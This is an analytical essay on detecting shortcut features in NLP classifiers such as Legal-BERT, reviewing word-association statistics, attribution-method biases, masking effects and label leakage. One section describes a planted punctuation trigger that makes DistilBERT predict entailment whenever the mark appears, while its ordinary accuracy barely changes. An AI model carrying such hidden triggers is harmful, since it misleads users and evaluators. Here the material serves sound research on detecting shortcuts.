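PMI gives the top rank to the word that occurs only once. LMI corrects this but favors common words too much, because its first factor is essentially a word count. "The" scores almost as high as "represented" although it barely distinguishes the classes. If 50 more of its occurrences were in class A, bringing the share there to 52.1%, its LMI would be 0.0015 and it would rank first. A model's evidence words may therefore have high LMI only because they are common.

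*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), an early example of using LMI for this purpose, applied it to FEVER, a dataset of claims labelled by whether written evidence supports or refutes them. It used LMI because p(y | w) favours rare phrases. For refuted claims, "did not" ranked first, with 83% of its occurrences in claims with that label. "Yet to" had half the LMI of "did not", although 90% of its occurrences were in refuted claims. This list is useful because negation was a real shortcut in FEVER. The equivalent list for supported claims, given in *FaVIQ* (2021), is "is a", "a film", "of the", "is an", "in the" and "in a". Some studies set a minimum count, such as the 50 occurrences in *AmbiFC* (2021), but this removes only rare phrases and leaves "of the" in the list.

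The z-statistic separates "the" and "represented" much better. Gardner and colleagues applied it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. A word then needs a z of about 5, so "represented" would pass and "the" would not. With two equally common classes, a word that occurs fewer than 25 times cannot reach a z of 5.

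But z also increases in proportion to the square root of n, the word's frequency. If "the" made up 7% of the 14.6 million words in the Strasbourg training cases, it would occur about a million times. If 51.4% of those occurrences were in one class, z would be 29. The words with the highest z for SNLI's neutral label are "for" and "to". *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) therefore drops stop words before ranking by z.

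### Adapting the statistics to legal documents

The z-statistic treats every occurrence of a word as independent. This is tolerable for SNLI's short sentences, but not for statements of facts, which repeat the same words many times. For content words, counting the cases that contain a word is safer than counting its occurrences.

Counting documents doesn't work for function words, because "the" occurs in every case and its z would always be zero. A researcher could instead compute how often the word occurs per 1,000 words in each case, compare the averages for cases with and without a violation, and shuffle the labels among the cases to see how large a difference would arise by chance. This test would suit the claim that Legal-BERT learned a shortcut from function words, and it requires only the training set.

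The normal approximation behind z is poor when expected counts are small, so an exact test is better for rare labels. For Article 9 in Task A, for example, p₀ is about 0.005, so a word that appears in 200 cases would be expected in about one Article 9 case.

### Why a correlated word may not be a shortcut

Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but competent readers don't judge a review by that word alone because they know it can be negated or sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues call a task a "competency problem" if no single word in it gives any information about the label.

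This standard is plausible for a judge's decision on whether a detention was lawful, but it makes little sense for tasks that largely amount to recognising a topic, such as LEDGAR and Task B.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that this definition groups very different correlations together. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both correlated with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in a causal sense. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the second kind of word, which the label really depends on, is more common in language tasks.

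Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. If negated and plain statements are equally common in positive and negative reviews, "not" has a z near zero, yet adding it to a sentence still reverses the meaning. A low z therefore doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant.

Another objection is that single words are too small a unit. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. But balancing all combinations of words would leave nothing to learn.

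The statistics are still useful, but these objections limit what a high score can show. In a legal dataset, "detention" will probably have a high z for Article 5 because the article is about detention, while "represented" may have an equally high z for no legal reason. A word with a high lift and a strong association with the label is a good candidate for a shortcut, but someone who knows the law has to judge whether the association is legitimate.

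### Whether the model follows the association

A pattern in the training data may not have affected the model. Gardner and colleagues checked this by giving fine-tuned models a single word as input, with the rest left empty. On SNLI, the average probability the model gave to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, it was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so these results may not carry over to whole sentences.

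Serrano and colleagues instead used ordinary test data, comparing a model's accuracy on examples where a word appears with its usual label and on examples where it appears with a different one. For example, "nobody" appears in 2,368 pairs labelled as contradictions in SNLI's training set and in only 13 pairs with other labels. A model that relies on the word should do worse on the unusual pairs.

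In an invented legal example, "represented" appears with its usual label in 190 test cases and with a different label in ten. The model gets 171 of the usual cases right (90%) and four of the unusual ones (40%). If its 25 errors were spread at random over all 200 cases, a gap this large would occur about three times in 10,000. Serrano and colleagues pooled the 50 most strongly associated words per label and found p-values of at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on SNLI and on a dataset of duplicate questions. On a third dataset, with weaker associations, the p-values for three training runs were 0.006, 0.02 and 0.05.

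They then weighted the training examples to even out the labels for thousands of words at once. The new models, including those without pretraining, still showed strong evidence of bias. One likely reason is that the weights strengthened associations between word pairs and labels. So label imbalance for single words in a training set is an unreliable guide to what a model learned from it.

Another limitation of the test in law is that cases that describe a detention but don't involve Article 5 may be harder to classify, so even a model that weighed the facts correctly could do worse on them.

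### A chance level for Du and colleagues' results

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, compared attribution scores with label association. They fine-tuned BERT on FEVER and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. For each label, they ranked the training words by LMI and called the top 5% the head of the distribution. They used integrated gradients to find the highest-scoring words in every training example and checked whether these words were in the head.

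| Dataset | Top word in the head | At least one of the top two | At least one of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues call these ratios high and conclude that the models have a strong preference for words in the head, but they don't compare the ratios with a chance level. The head contains 5% of the *distinct* words, and these are mostly common ones such as stop words, punctuation and numbers. The chance level is therefore not simply 5%, and 25.3% cannot be read as five times chance.

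Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of the true chance level. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the 1,500 most common account for 72% of running text. The LMI head would cover less, because perhaps half of the common words appear less often than average with any given label. If the head consists of every second word among the 3,000 most common, it covers about 39% of the text. A word picked at random from the text would then be in the head more often than BERT's top word was on either dataset.

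This estimate is crude, and the true figure depends on details such as whether each example was checked against the head for its own label. But it is enough to show that 25.3% and 10.8% are not evidence of a preference for the head, and they could even indicate a preference for words outside it. In the table, among the MNLI examples whose top word was outside the head, the second word was in it 35% of the time, which also hints that the highest-scoring word isn't especially likely to come from the head. Counting the share of head words in every example would settle whether there is a preference.

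The scores are also hard to interpret because Du and colleagues ran integrated gradients only through the layers they had added on top of BERT. The inputs to those layers were BERT's output vectors, which already mix information from the whole text, so a high score for "not" may partly reflect other words.

A more convincing result of theirs is that on MNLI, the top word was in the second sentence in 76% to 96% of examples, depending on the label. The second sentence is usually shorter, so a word picked at random would be there less than half the time. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that mostly uses one of them is probably taking shortcuts based on how annotators wrote it.

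### The planted quotation mark

In the same paper, Du and colleagues created a punctuation shortcut. They put an unusual double quotation mark in front of the second sentence in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the result. When they added the mark to every example in a difficult test set, the model predicted entailment every time, whatever the correct label. On ordinary test data without the mark, its accuracy was 82.0%, against 82.4% for a model trained on the original data.

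A model can learn to decide by a meaningless punctuation mark, and ordinary accuracy barely reveals it. This supports the general worry behind the Legal-BERT study. The mark stood out in the training data because it almost always came with the same label, which gives it a z of about 160. Its frequency doesn't explain why the model learned it. About 13,000 training examples contained the mark, or roughly one token in a thousand if a sentence pair has 30 words, while full stops and "the" are far more common.

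Researchers could run the same experiment on Task A by adding a rare punctuation mark to some of the cases with a violation. If the attribution method gives the mark a high lift, the method can detect punctuation shortcuts of this strength. Otherwise, a list without suspicious punctuation would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use such shortcuts.

Looking at individual training examples may help with shortcuts that nobody planted. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, by Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, combines word scores with methods that trace a prediction to particular training examples. In a legal study, a lawyer could read the training cases behind a prediction and see whether a highlighted word comes from the facts or from a standard phrase.

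### Searching the pretraining data

Comparing the list with pretraining frequencies requires the pretraining data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. A researcher can use word counts from an open corpus instead. This works well enough for "the", which has a similar frequency in most English text, but less well for "remand", whose frequency depends on how much legal text the corpus contains.

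Tools such as infini-gram make counting fast for open corpora. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which is a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each position. All occurrences of "no longer good law" are therefore next to one another. The tool finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 40 steps each for a trillion tokens. The count is the number of entries from the first to the last, inclusive.

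*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's output back to its training data, which contain trillions of tokens. The tool, built on infini-gram, finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data and ranks the documents that contain them. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match and the remaining fragments occurred in many documents. Court documents could cause the same problem if one version gives the applicant's name and another only the initials, although counts of single words are not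 affected.

Results from these tools also need to be compared with what chance would produce. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the output tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The paper concludes that the overlap is concentrated in the reasoning. But a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it. If the decision makes up 1% of the output, we would expect 1% of the matches to fall in it by chance.

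Another approach is to search by meaning, which can find paraphrases that exact matching misses. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that shows attribution scores for a prompt to an OLMo model alongside the most similar documents in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. However, similarity to a prompt doesn't show that a document influenced the answer, and ELIA searches with the whole prompt rather than the words with the highest scores.

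For legal classifiers, searching the training data for whole cases may be more useful than counting words. If the Strasbourg judgments in Legal-BERT's pretraining data include cases from the test set, the model may have been trained on the answers before fine-tuning. An exact search for a few distinctive sentences from each test case could find overlaps that word counts would miss.

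## Why punctuation and function words rank high

The word "the" may top Chen and colleagues' list only because it is so common. Suppose a later study compares the evidence words with a random draw and finds 7% of all occurrences of "the" in the top 5% by score, a lift of 1.4, with similar lifts for commas and full stops. Frequency alone would not explain these results. The model may rely on these words because they track drafting style, but the lifts could also come from the scoring method, unnatural masked text, the way transformers process punctuation, or the legal importance of some function words.

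Noise alone is not a good explanation. Random error of the same size in every score would push all lifts towards 1, because each word would get into the top 5% about equally often. Explaining a lift of 1.4 requires a reason why the scores favour these words in particular.

### Drafting style and document structure

Chen and colleagues argue that changes in writing style, such as using function words more or less often, can affect Legal-BERT's predictions. This is plausible, because function words reveal a lot about who wrote a text. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of words such as "upon" to show that James Madison probably wrote the disputed Federalist papers. But Chen and colleagues masked one token at a time, which can't show whether Legal-BERT responds to style.

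A better test starts with a simple classifier that receives only the rate of each function word per 1,000 words. If it can't predict violations better than a guess based on how common each Convention article is, these rates probably give Legal-BERT little useful information. If it can, the researcher still has to find out whether Legal-BERT uses them. One way is to rewrite the facts of some cases in the style typical of cases without a violation. If the active voice is more common in those cases, for example, "the applicant had been detained by the police" becomes "the police had detained the applicant". A lawyer then confirms that the facts are the same. If the score for a violation consistently falls after these rewrites and rises after rewrites in the opposite direction, the model is using style.

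Document structure is easier to examine. A full stop after a paragraph number and a full stop at the end of a sentence are the same token, so the charts in the 2024 study combine them. Calculating lift separately for each would show whether full stops rank high because of numbering.

### Preferences of the scoring method

Erasure is biased in at least one way. It underrates words whose content the text repeats, which leaves more of the top 5% to other words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases by applying attribution methods to models that had nothing to learn, because both the 20-token inputs and their labels were random. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third contained assorted punctuation marks, each used once per input.

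Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a larger 2024 redesign of BERT, on 8,000 examples from each dataset, using ten random seeds per model. As expected, the models did no better than guessing, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.55. They then recorded the highest-scoring token in each of 1,000 test inputs, using six methods: a version of SHAP, LIME, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and both gradient methods multiplied by the input. Without bias, each kind of token and each of the 20 positions should rank first equally often.

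They measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

JS(P, Q) = √[ ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ]

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M). The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a method picks full stops 60% of the time and commas 40%, its distance from an even split is about 0.09. The table gives the distances from an even distribution, averaged over the six methods after pooling the ten seeds.

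| Random inputs | Token bias, BERT | Token bias, ModernBERT | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| full stop, comma | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| assorted punctuation | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The methods differ widely, which the averages don't show. Plain gradients had a position bias of 0.66 with ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, mostly because they picked tokens at the start of the text. With BERT on the "table" data, integrated gradients multiplied by the input had the highest token bias of the six methods, 0.12. This is probably standard integrated gradients, which already includes a multiplication by the input.

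These distances measure how strong a preference is, but not which token it favours. Kamp and colleagues describe one case in which integrated gradients with ModernBERT favoured full stops over commas. The favoured token can also change with the random seed. For BERT, the token distributions from two seeds were on average 0.19 apart, about twice the pooled distance from an even distribution (0.09), so the preferences of individual runs must partly cancel out when pooled. A list of evidence words could therefore favour full stops after one training run and commas after the next.

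At least some of the methods must have added a bias of their own, because they disagreed about the same trained models. Some of the measured bias may still come from the model, since a model trained on random labels responds to some tokens more than others. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled score mixes the two. The method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even distribution in all six comparisons for position and four of six for tokens. They cautiously take this as a sign that outlying explanations are less reliable. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to even, the one furthest from even will usually be furthest from the others as well.

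They also checked whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two common measures of how much a prediction depends on the top-ranked words, would reveal the bias. On the assorted punctuation, every average was between −0.07 and 0.01, even for plain gradients, which had by far the strongest token bias there. (The paper's verbal definitions of the two measures are swapped relative to its formulas, but this doesn't matter here.) These values are correct, because the predictions hardly depended on any token. But a sufficiency near zero normally counts as a good result, so a researcher who looked only at sufficiency would have accepted all six rankings.

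The last experiment used a real task, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three causal sentences or three non-causal ones, in every possible order, and BERT and ModernBERT both reached F1 scores above 0.98. With BERT, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". With ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked causal verbs, topic words, determiners and punctuation. The methods picked more function words and punctuation in the non-causal texts. Kamp and colleagues attribute this to the lack of causal words, but they give no counts.

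Something similar could easily happen in law. The text of a case with no violation may contain no words that are evidence for "no violation", but a top-5% cutoff still selects some. If the lift of "the" is much higher in cases without a violation than in cases with one, the cutoff may be selecting it partly because there are no better candidates.

Kamp and colleagues didn't test erasure, and they looked at one word in 20 rather than the top 5% of a long document, so we can't tell from their results how much of the Legal-BERT list comes from the method. Their results do show that this kind of bias exists. A researcher can look for it by applying several scoring methods to the same trained model, then repeating the comparison with other seeds.

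### Masking and unfamiliar text

Fine-tuning data don't contain mask markers, so a masked statement of facts is unlike anything the classifier has learned to label. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that people expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data, but its response to unfamiliar input depends partly on its random initial weights. They reject an older objection that the drop in the score could come from either the strangeness of the input or the missing information. For a given trained model, they argue, the cause is clear because only the token changed.

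In one example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask marker, so the masked input is the same for every word. The training data never included that input, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary, yet every word's score is measured against that output.

The problem is milder when the researcher masks one token in 512. BERT's pretraining replaced about 12% of tokens with the mask marker, so the model has at least processed such text before. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) found in medical data that the distortion depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. But most effects in a list of evidence words are also tiny. In the invented case from the first section, masking a comma lowered the score by 0.002, and even a slight distortion could be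 that large.

The distortion must also differ between words to change the ranking. If masking any token lowered the score by 0.001, the order would stay the same. Masking a full stop could distort the text more than masking a word, because it may run two sentences together. Masking a word like "of" might distort it less than masking "detention", because BERT can usually guess a missing "of" from its neighbours but not a missing "detention". Unfamiliar text is therefore a less convincing explanation for the high rank of function words than for the high rank of punctuation.

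Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Models kept the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the tokens with the mask marker or stopped the model from attending to them. With BERT on film-review sentences, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with all-zero embeddings than with the mask marker. The researchers therefore used a row of mask markers as the reference input for integrated gradients, instead of the zeros that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. A researcher who uses zeros should check that "the" has a similar lift with mask markers.

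Their remedy is to include such inputs in fine-tuning. They added to each batch a copy of every example that kept its label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on the incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. To study single-token erasure, it would make more sense to mask only a few tokens per copy. However, this fine-tuning produces a different model, whose evidence words may differ from the original's.

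Sridhar and colleagues avoid retraining. They measure the distortion by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and incomplete texts:

bias = KL(class shares with tokens missing ‖ class shares on complete texts)

If a model splits complete texts evenly between two classes but splits incomplete ones 30 to 70, the bias is 0.08, computed with natural logarithms. A small correction, Wz + b, is then fitted to the raw scores z for incomplete inputs so that the predictions match those for the complete inputs. For Task A's ten articles, W and b would contain only 110 numbers in total.

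The measure and the correction are both hard to apply to Legal-BERT. Masking one word changes so few predictions in Task A that the class shares would barely change, so a researcher would have to compare average scores instead. A correction that rescales each article's score separately would affect all the masked versions of a document in the same way, so only a correction that mixes the articles' scores could change the ranking of the words.

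A simpler check is to replace the token with another natural one, such as a semicolon for a comma or "a" for "the". If the lift disappears, it probably came from the mask marker.

### Punctuation inside the model

Some models store information from the surrounding words at punctuation marks. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023) identified a direction in a model's vectors that represents whether a text is positive or negative. When they removed this direction at every token, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. It lost 36% when they removed the direction only at commas, although a comma is neither positive nor negative.

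In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several generative models to reconstruct a text from the vectors of its last token. This worked best when the token was a determiner or a punctuation mark and worst when it was a noun. When they deleted punctuation from exam questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9%. Deleting stop words instead lowered it to 36.5%. The deletion results are weaker evidence that these tokens store information about the text, because deleting words like "not" changes the question. When GPT-4o deleted only words it classified as unnecessary, accuracy was 40.3%, but the paper doesn't compare this with deleting an equal number of other words.

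The effect varies between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three generative models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy stayed high when the researchers set every vector to zero except those at full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they removed those instead. The same was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. Part of the GPT-2 result may come from the question mark's position at the end of the prompt, where a generative model normally makes its prediction.

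All these models read from left to right, so the full stop is the earliest position with access to the whole sentence. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), this makes it a natural place for a summary. This explanation doesn't apply to BERT, which reads in both directions and has a separate marker for summarising the text.

In BERT, punctuation seems to have a different role. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, the marker at the end of each text segment, and that heads in the deepest layers often attend to full stops and commas. They doubted that the separator stores information about its segment, because attention from the separator went almost entirely to separators rather than the words it would have to summarise. Changing the amount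 of attention to the separator also had little effect on the output. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the head has nothing useful to add.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) calculates a token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the vector it passes on. For example, a comma with a weight of 0.60 and a vector of length 0.1 would contribute 0.06, whereas a noun with a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 2 would contribute 0.20. In BERT, separators, full stops and commas had large weights but mostly small contributions. More frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports that standard-size BERT discounts frequent words in a similar way, the large version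 discounts them more, and smaller versions do not. Legal-BERT is the standard size, so these results are evidence against it relying heavily on "the" and commas, although fine-tuning on legal cases could have changed this.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) explains why a model would need such tokens. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can put nearly all its weight on tokens that pass on very little information. In BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs, the paper traces over 97% of the extreme values in two late layers to separators, full stops and commas. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern for BERT's start marker and separator. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that punctuation in a translation model received attention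 in proportion to its frequency in the training data. So attention can match training frequency for reasons unrelated to any label.

Masking a comma could still have an effect if some attention heads then shift to other words, but this effect should be small in a text with dozens of other commas. Masking is also a poor test of whether the comma stores information, because the mask token takes the comma's position and can collect the same information.

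Intervening inside the model is better than changing the input. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) did this in *Deneb-Vritra* with a relative of ModernBERT that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. After they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name in 67% of cases. Blocking attention from each option's marker to its name in four of the 28 layers cut this to 16%, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%. In Legal-BERT, a researcher could block attention to full stops and commas a few layers at a time and compare the effect with that of blocking attention to an equal number of other tokens.

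A large drop wouldn't prove that the punctuation holds information, since blocking it also removes tokens that idle heads rely on. Chauhan and colleagues' swapping experiment can distinguish between these two explanations. They replaced the vector at a prompt's first full stop with one from a different prompt. When they did this in DeepSeek's layer 4, the answers matched the other prompt about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% in the layers before and after. In Legal-BERT, if replacing a full stop's vector in a tax case with one from a torture case raises the score for Article 3, the full stop from the torture case carries information about that case.

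### Function words with legal meaning

Chen and colleagues excluded "of", which can mark ownership, from their attack on prepositions. They also excluded "for", because it can indicate whether someone acted on purpose, and prepositions between numbers. They mention no such exceptions for their attack on function words in general.

Other function words can matter as much. Article 5 allows detention "after conviction" and arrest "for the purpose of" bringing a suspect before a judge. Police may have searched a home "with" a warrant or "without" one. "Had", another of the top evidence words, often shows that one event came before another, which matters when deciding whether the police had informed a suspect of his rights before questioning him.

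This doesn't show that Legal-BERT uses these words in this way. Most occurrences of "of" have no special legal meaning, as in "the city of Vilnius", and the study doesn't report which occurrences ranked highly. To test this, a lawyer who hasn't seen the scores could mark the legally relevant occurrences in a sample. Suppose the lawyer marks 150 of 1,000 occurrences of "of", and the method selected 18 of these (12%) and 51 of the other 850 (6%). The lift is about 1.4 overall, 2.4 for the legally relevant occurrences and 1.2 for the rest. The sample should also include words like "the" next to the same legal terms. If those words have an equally high lift, it probably comes from being next to a legal term rather than from the words' own meaning.

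### Retraining on shuffled labels

Shuffling the training labels helps test all five explanations. The researcher randomly reassigns the sets of violated articles among the training cases, fine-tunes Legal-BERT again with several seeds, and repeats the analysis on the same test documents. The labels are as common as before but no longer related to the facts. If the lift of "the" only falls from 1.4 to 1.35, the model's reliance on style or legal meaning is unlikely to be the main cause of the high lift. If it falls to 1, the scoring method alone doesn't seem to cause the high lift.

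The result should be treated with some caution, because a model trained on shuffled labels may give almost the same score to every document, and a method could rank words differently when the effects are that small. Shuffling also doesn't remove what the model learned about punctuation in pretraining. The checks in the table are therefore still necessary.

| Explanation | Prediction | Check | Lift after shuffling labels |
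|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting style or structure | A new style changes the scores even though the facts are the same | Train a classifier on function-word rates, then restyle the facts | About 1 |
| Preference of the scoring method | Lifts differ between methods applied to the same model | Compare several methods and seeds | Above 1 |
| Unfamiliar masked text | The lift shrinks when the replacement is a natural word | Replace tokens with alternatives, or include masked text in fine-tuning | Above 1 |
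| Information stored at punctuation | A full stop's vector from another case shifts the scores towards that case | Swap vectors between cases, and block attention to punctuation | Possibly above 1 |
| Legal meaning | Legally relevant occurrences rank higher than other occurrences of the same word | Have a lawyer mark occurrences without seeing the scores | About 1 |

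## Testing whether the listed words drive the prediction

Even a lift of 1.4 for "the" wouldn't show that Legal-BERT's predictions depend on the word. To show that, the researcher has to test the model on edited texts. The researcher also has to check whether the scoring method can find the right words, by testing it on a model whose evidence words are known in advance.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

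The two standard measures compare the score for a label on the full text x with the score after an edit. If r stands for the listed words, then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Suppose a classifier gives Article 5 a score of 0.81 on the full text, 0.74 on the top 5% of words alone, and 0.30 on the remaining words. Sufficiency is then 0.07 and comprehensiveness is 0.51. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are both evidence that the prediction depends on the listed words.

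Some papers count how often the predicted label changes instead of measuring the change in score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this for every possible list length and averages the results. Its version of sufficiency treats a high value as good, so readers have to check whether higher or lower is better in each paper. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses "soft" versions, which blank out a random part of each word's embedding, depending on the word's score, instead of removing whole words.

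No fixed value of sufficiency counts as good. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured sufficiency for passages that people had highlighted as reasons for a label. In one film review, the model was more confident when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence, which makes sufficiency negative. On the same highlighted passages from six datasets, sufficiency was positive overall for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly captures the effect of the words around the passage and is only meaningful as a comparison.

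Both edits give the model unfamiliar text, and keeping only 5% of the words makes the text far less familiar than masking a single comma does. Like erasure, comprehensiveness can also understate the importance of repeated evidence, since removing five of twenty mentions of a detention may leave the model's score high. Rescoring the remaining words after each round of removals helps, because the leftover mentions then move up the ranking.

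### Choosing the control words

For both measures, the simplest control is an equal number of random words from the same document. These words can be surprisingly informative. If a 984-word case refers to a detention 20 times, 49 words chosen at random have a 64% chance of including at least one of those references. With 40 references, the chance rises to 87%.

As a second control, the researcher matches each listed word with another that is about equally common in the document. If the listed words affect the prediction no more than the matched words do, word frequency may explain the result.

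The third control is a random set of tokens with as many content words as the list. If the list has nine content words and 40 function words and punctuation marks, the control draws the same numbers of each at random. If the list beats 49 random words but not this control, its advantage comes from how many content words it has rather than which ones.

For the Legal-BERT study, splitting the list would be even more useful. The researcher would run the classifier separately on the nine content words and on the 40 function words and punctuation marks. If the nine content words gave nearly the same F1 score as all 49 items, it would be hard to argue that the model's predictions depend on words like "the" and "of".

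### Label leakage and the 92.13% figure

When Chen and colleagues kept only the listed words, which made up 5% of the text, Legal-BERT retained 92.13% of its full-text F1 score, or about 66.7 out of 72.4. They don't report the score for a random 5% of the words. If a random 5% scored 60, the listed words would have recovered only 54% of the gap between that score and the full-text score.

The larger problem is that the words were chosen by their effect on the classifier's score for the true label. Suppose every statement of facts contains "beaten" and "compensated", and the court found a violation in half of the cases, so the presence of these words doesn't help predict the outcome. The classifier gives "violation" a score of 0.9 if it receives only "beaten", 0.1 if it receives only "compensated", and 0.52 if it receives both. On the full texts, it always predicts a violation and is right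 half the time.

Now a researcher keeps only the word in each case that most supports the true label. That word is "beaten" in every case with a violation and "compensated" in every other case. The classifier labels 100% of the cases correctly because the researcher used the true labels to choose the words, so each word reveals the label.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage as occurring when knowing that a particular method selected certain words changes the probability of the label, beyond the information in the words themselves. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that words chosen using the true label can predict it better than the full text does, even with an ideal predictor. In their example, leaving out "denies" from a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance of readmission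 from 55% to 80%.

They also tested this on real discharge summaries with a medical version of BERT. With several common attribution methods, the top-ranked words predicted readmission better than the full summary. Error in the model they used for testing could explain part of this advantage. But words chosen by methods that can't leak beat the full summary by much less on average, so leakage was probably the main cause.

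Legal-BERT's F1 score fell when Chen and colleagues reduced the text, but it might have fallen much further without leakage. When the model misses a violation of Article 3 on the full text, selecting words by the true label keeps those that support Article 3 and tends to drop those that count against it. The model may then answer correctly on the reduced text. Such cases raise the score of 66.7 but don't show how the model reached its original predictions.

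Selecting by the predicted label prevents this. In the example, the classifier predicts a violation every time, so the researcher keeps "beaten" in every case and accuracy stays at 50%. The score for a violation still rises from 0.52 to 0.9 because the word that pointed to no violation has been removed. Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. They propose choosing words that keep the scores of all labels close to their full-text values, which would preserve words on both sides. On the discharge summaries, this method did no better than LIME or SHAP with the predicted label.

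For Legal-BERT, I would therefore be inclined to trust a simpler measure over F1.

That measure is the share of cases in which the model makes the same prediction from the listed words as from the full text, whether or not the prediction is right. The comparison with control words is still necessary.

### Retraining on reduced texts

Another way to handle unfamiliar text is to train a new model on it. In a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which began in image recognition, a researcher removes the top-ranked parts of every training and test example, trains a new model, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. If removing the top-ranked parts lowers accuracy more, the ranking method found parts that mattered.

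*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to text by masking the top-ranked words in steps of 10%. It found that redundancy can make a correct ranking look wrong. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a model retrained on the masked text can still do well. The paper's Recursive ROAR therefore recomputes the importance scores after each step. On long hospital records labelled for diabetes, the gradient method passed only the recursive test. Statements of facts are similarly long and repetitive, so the recursive version suits them better.

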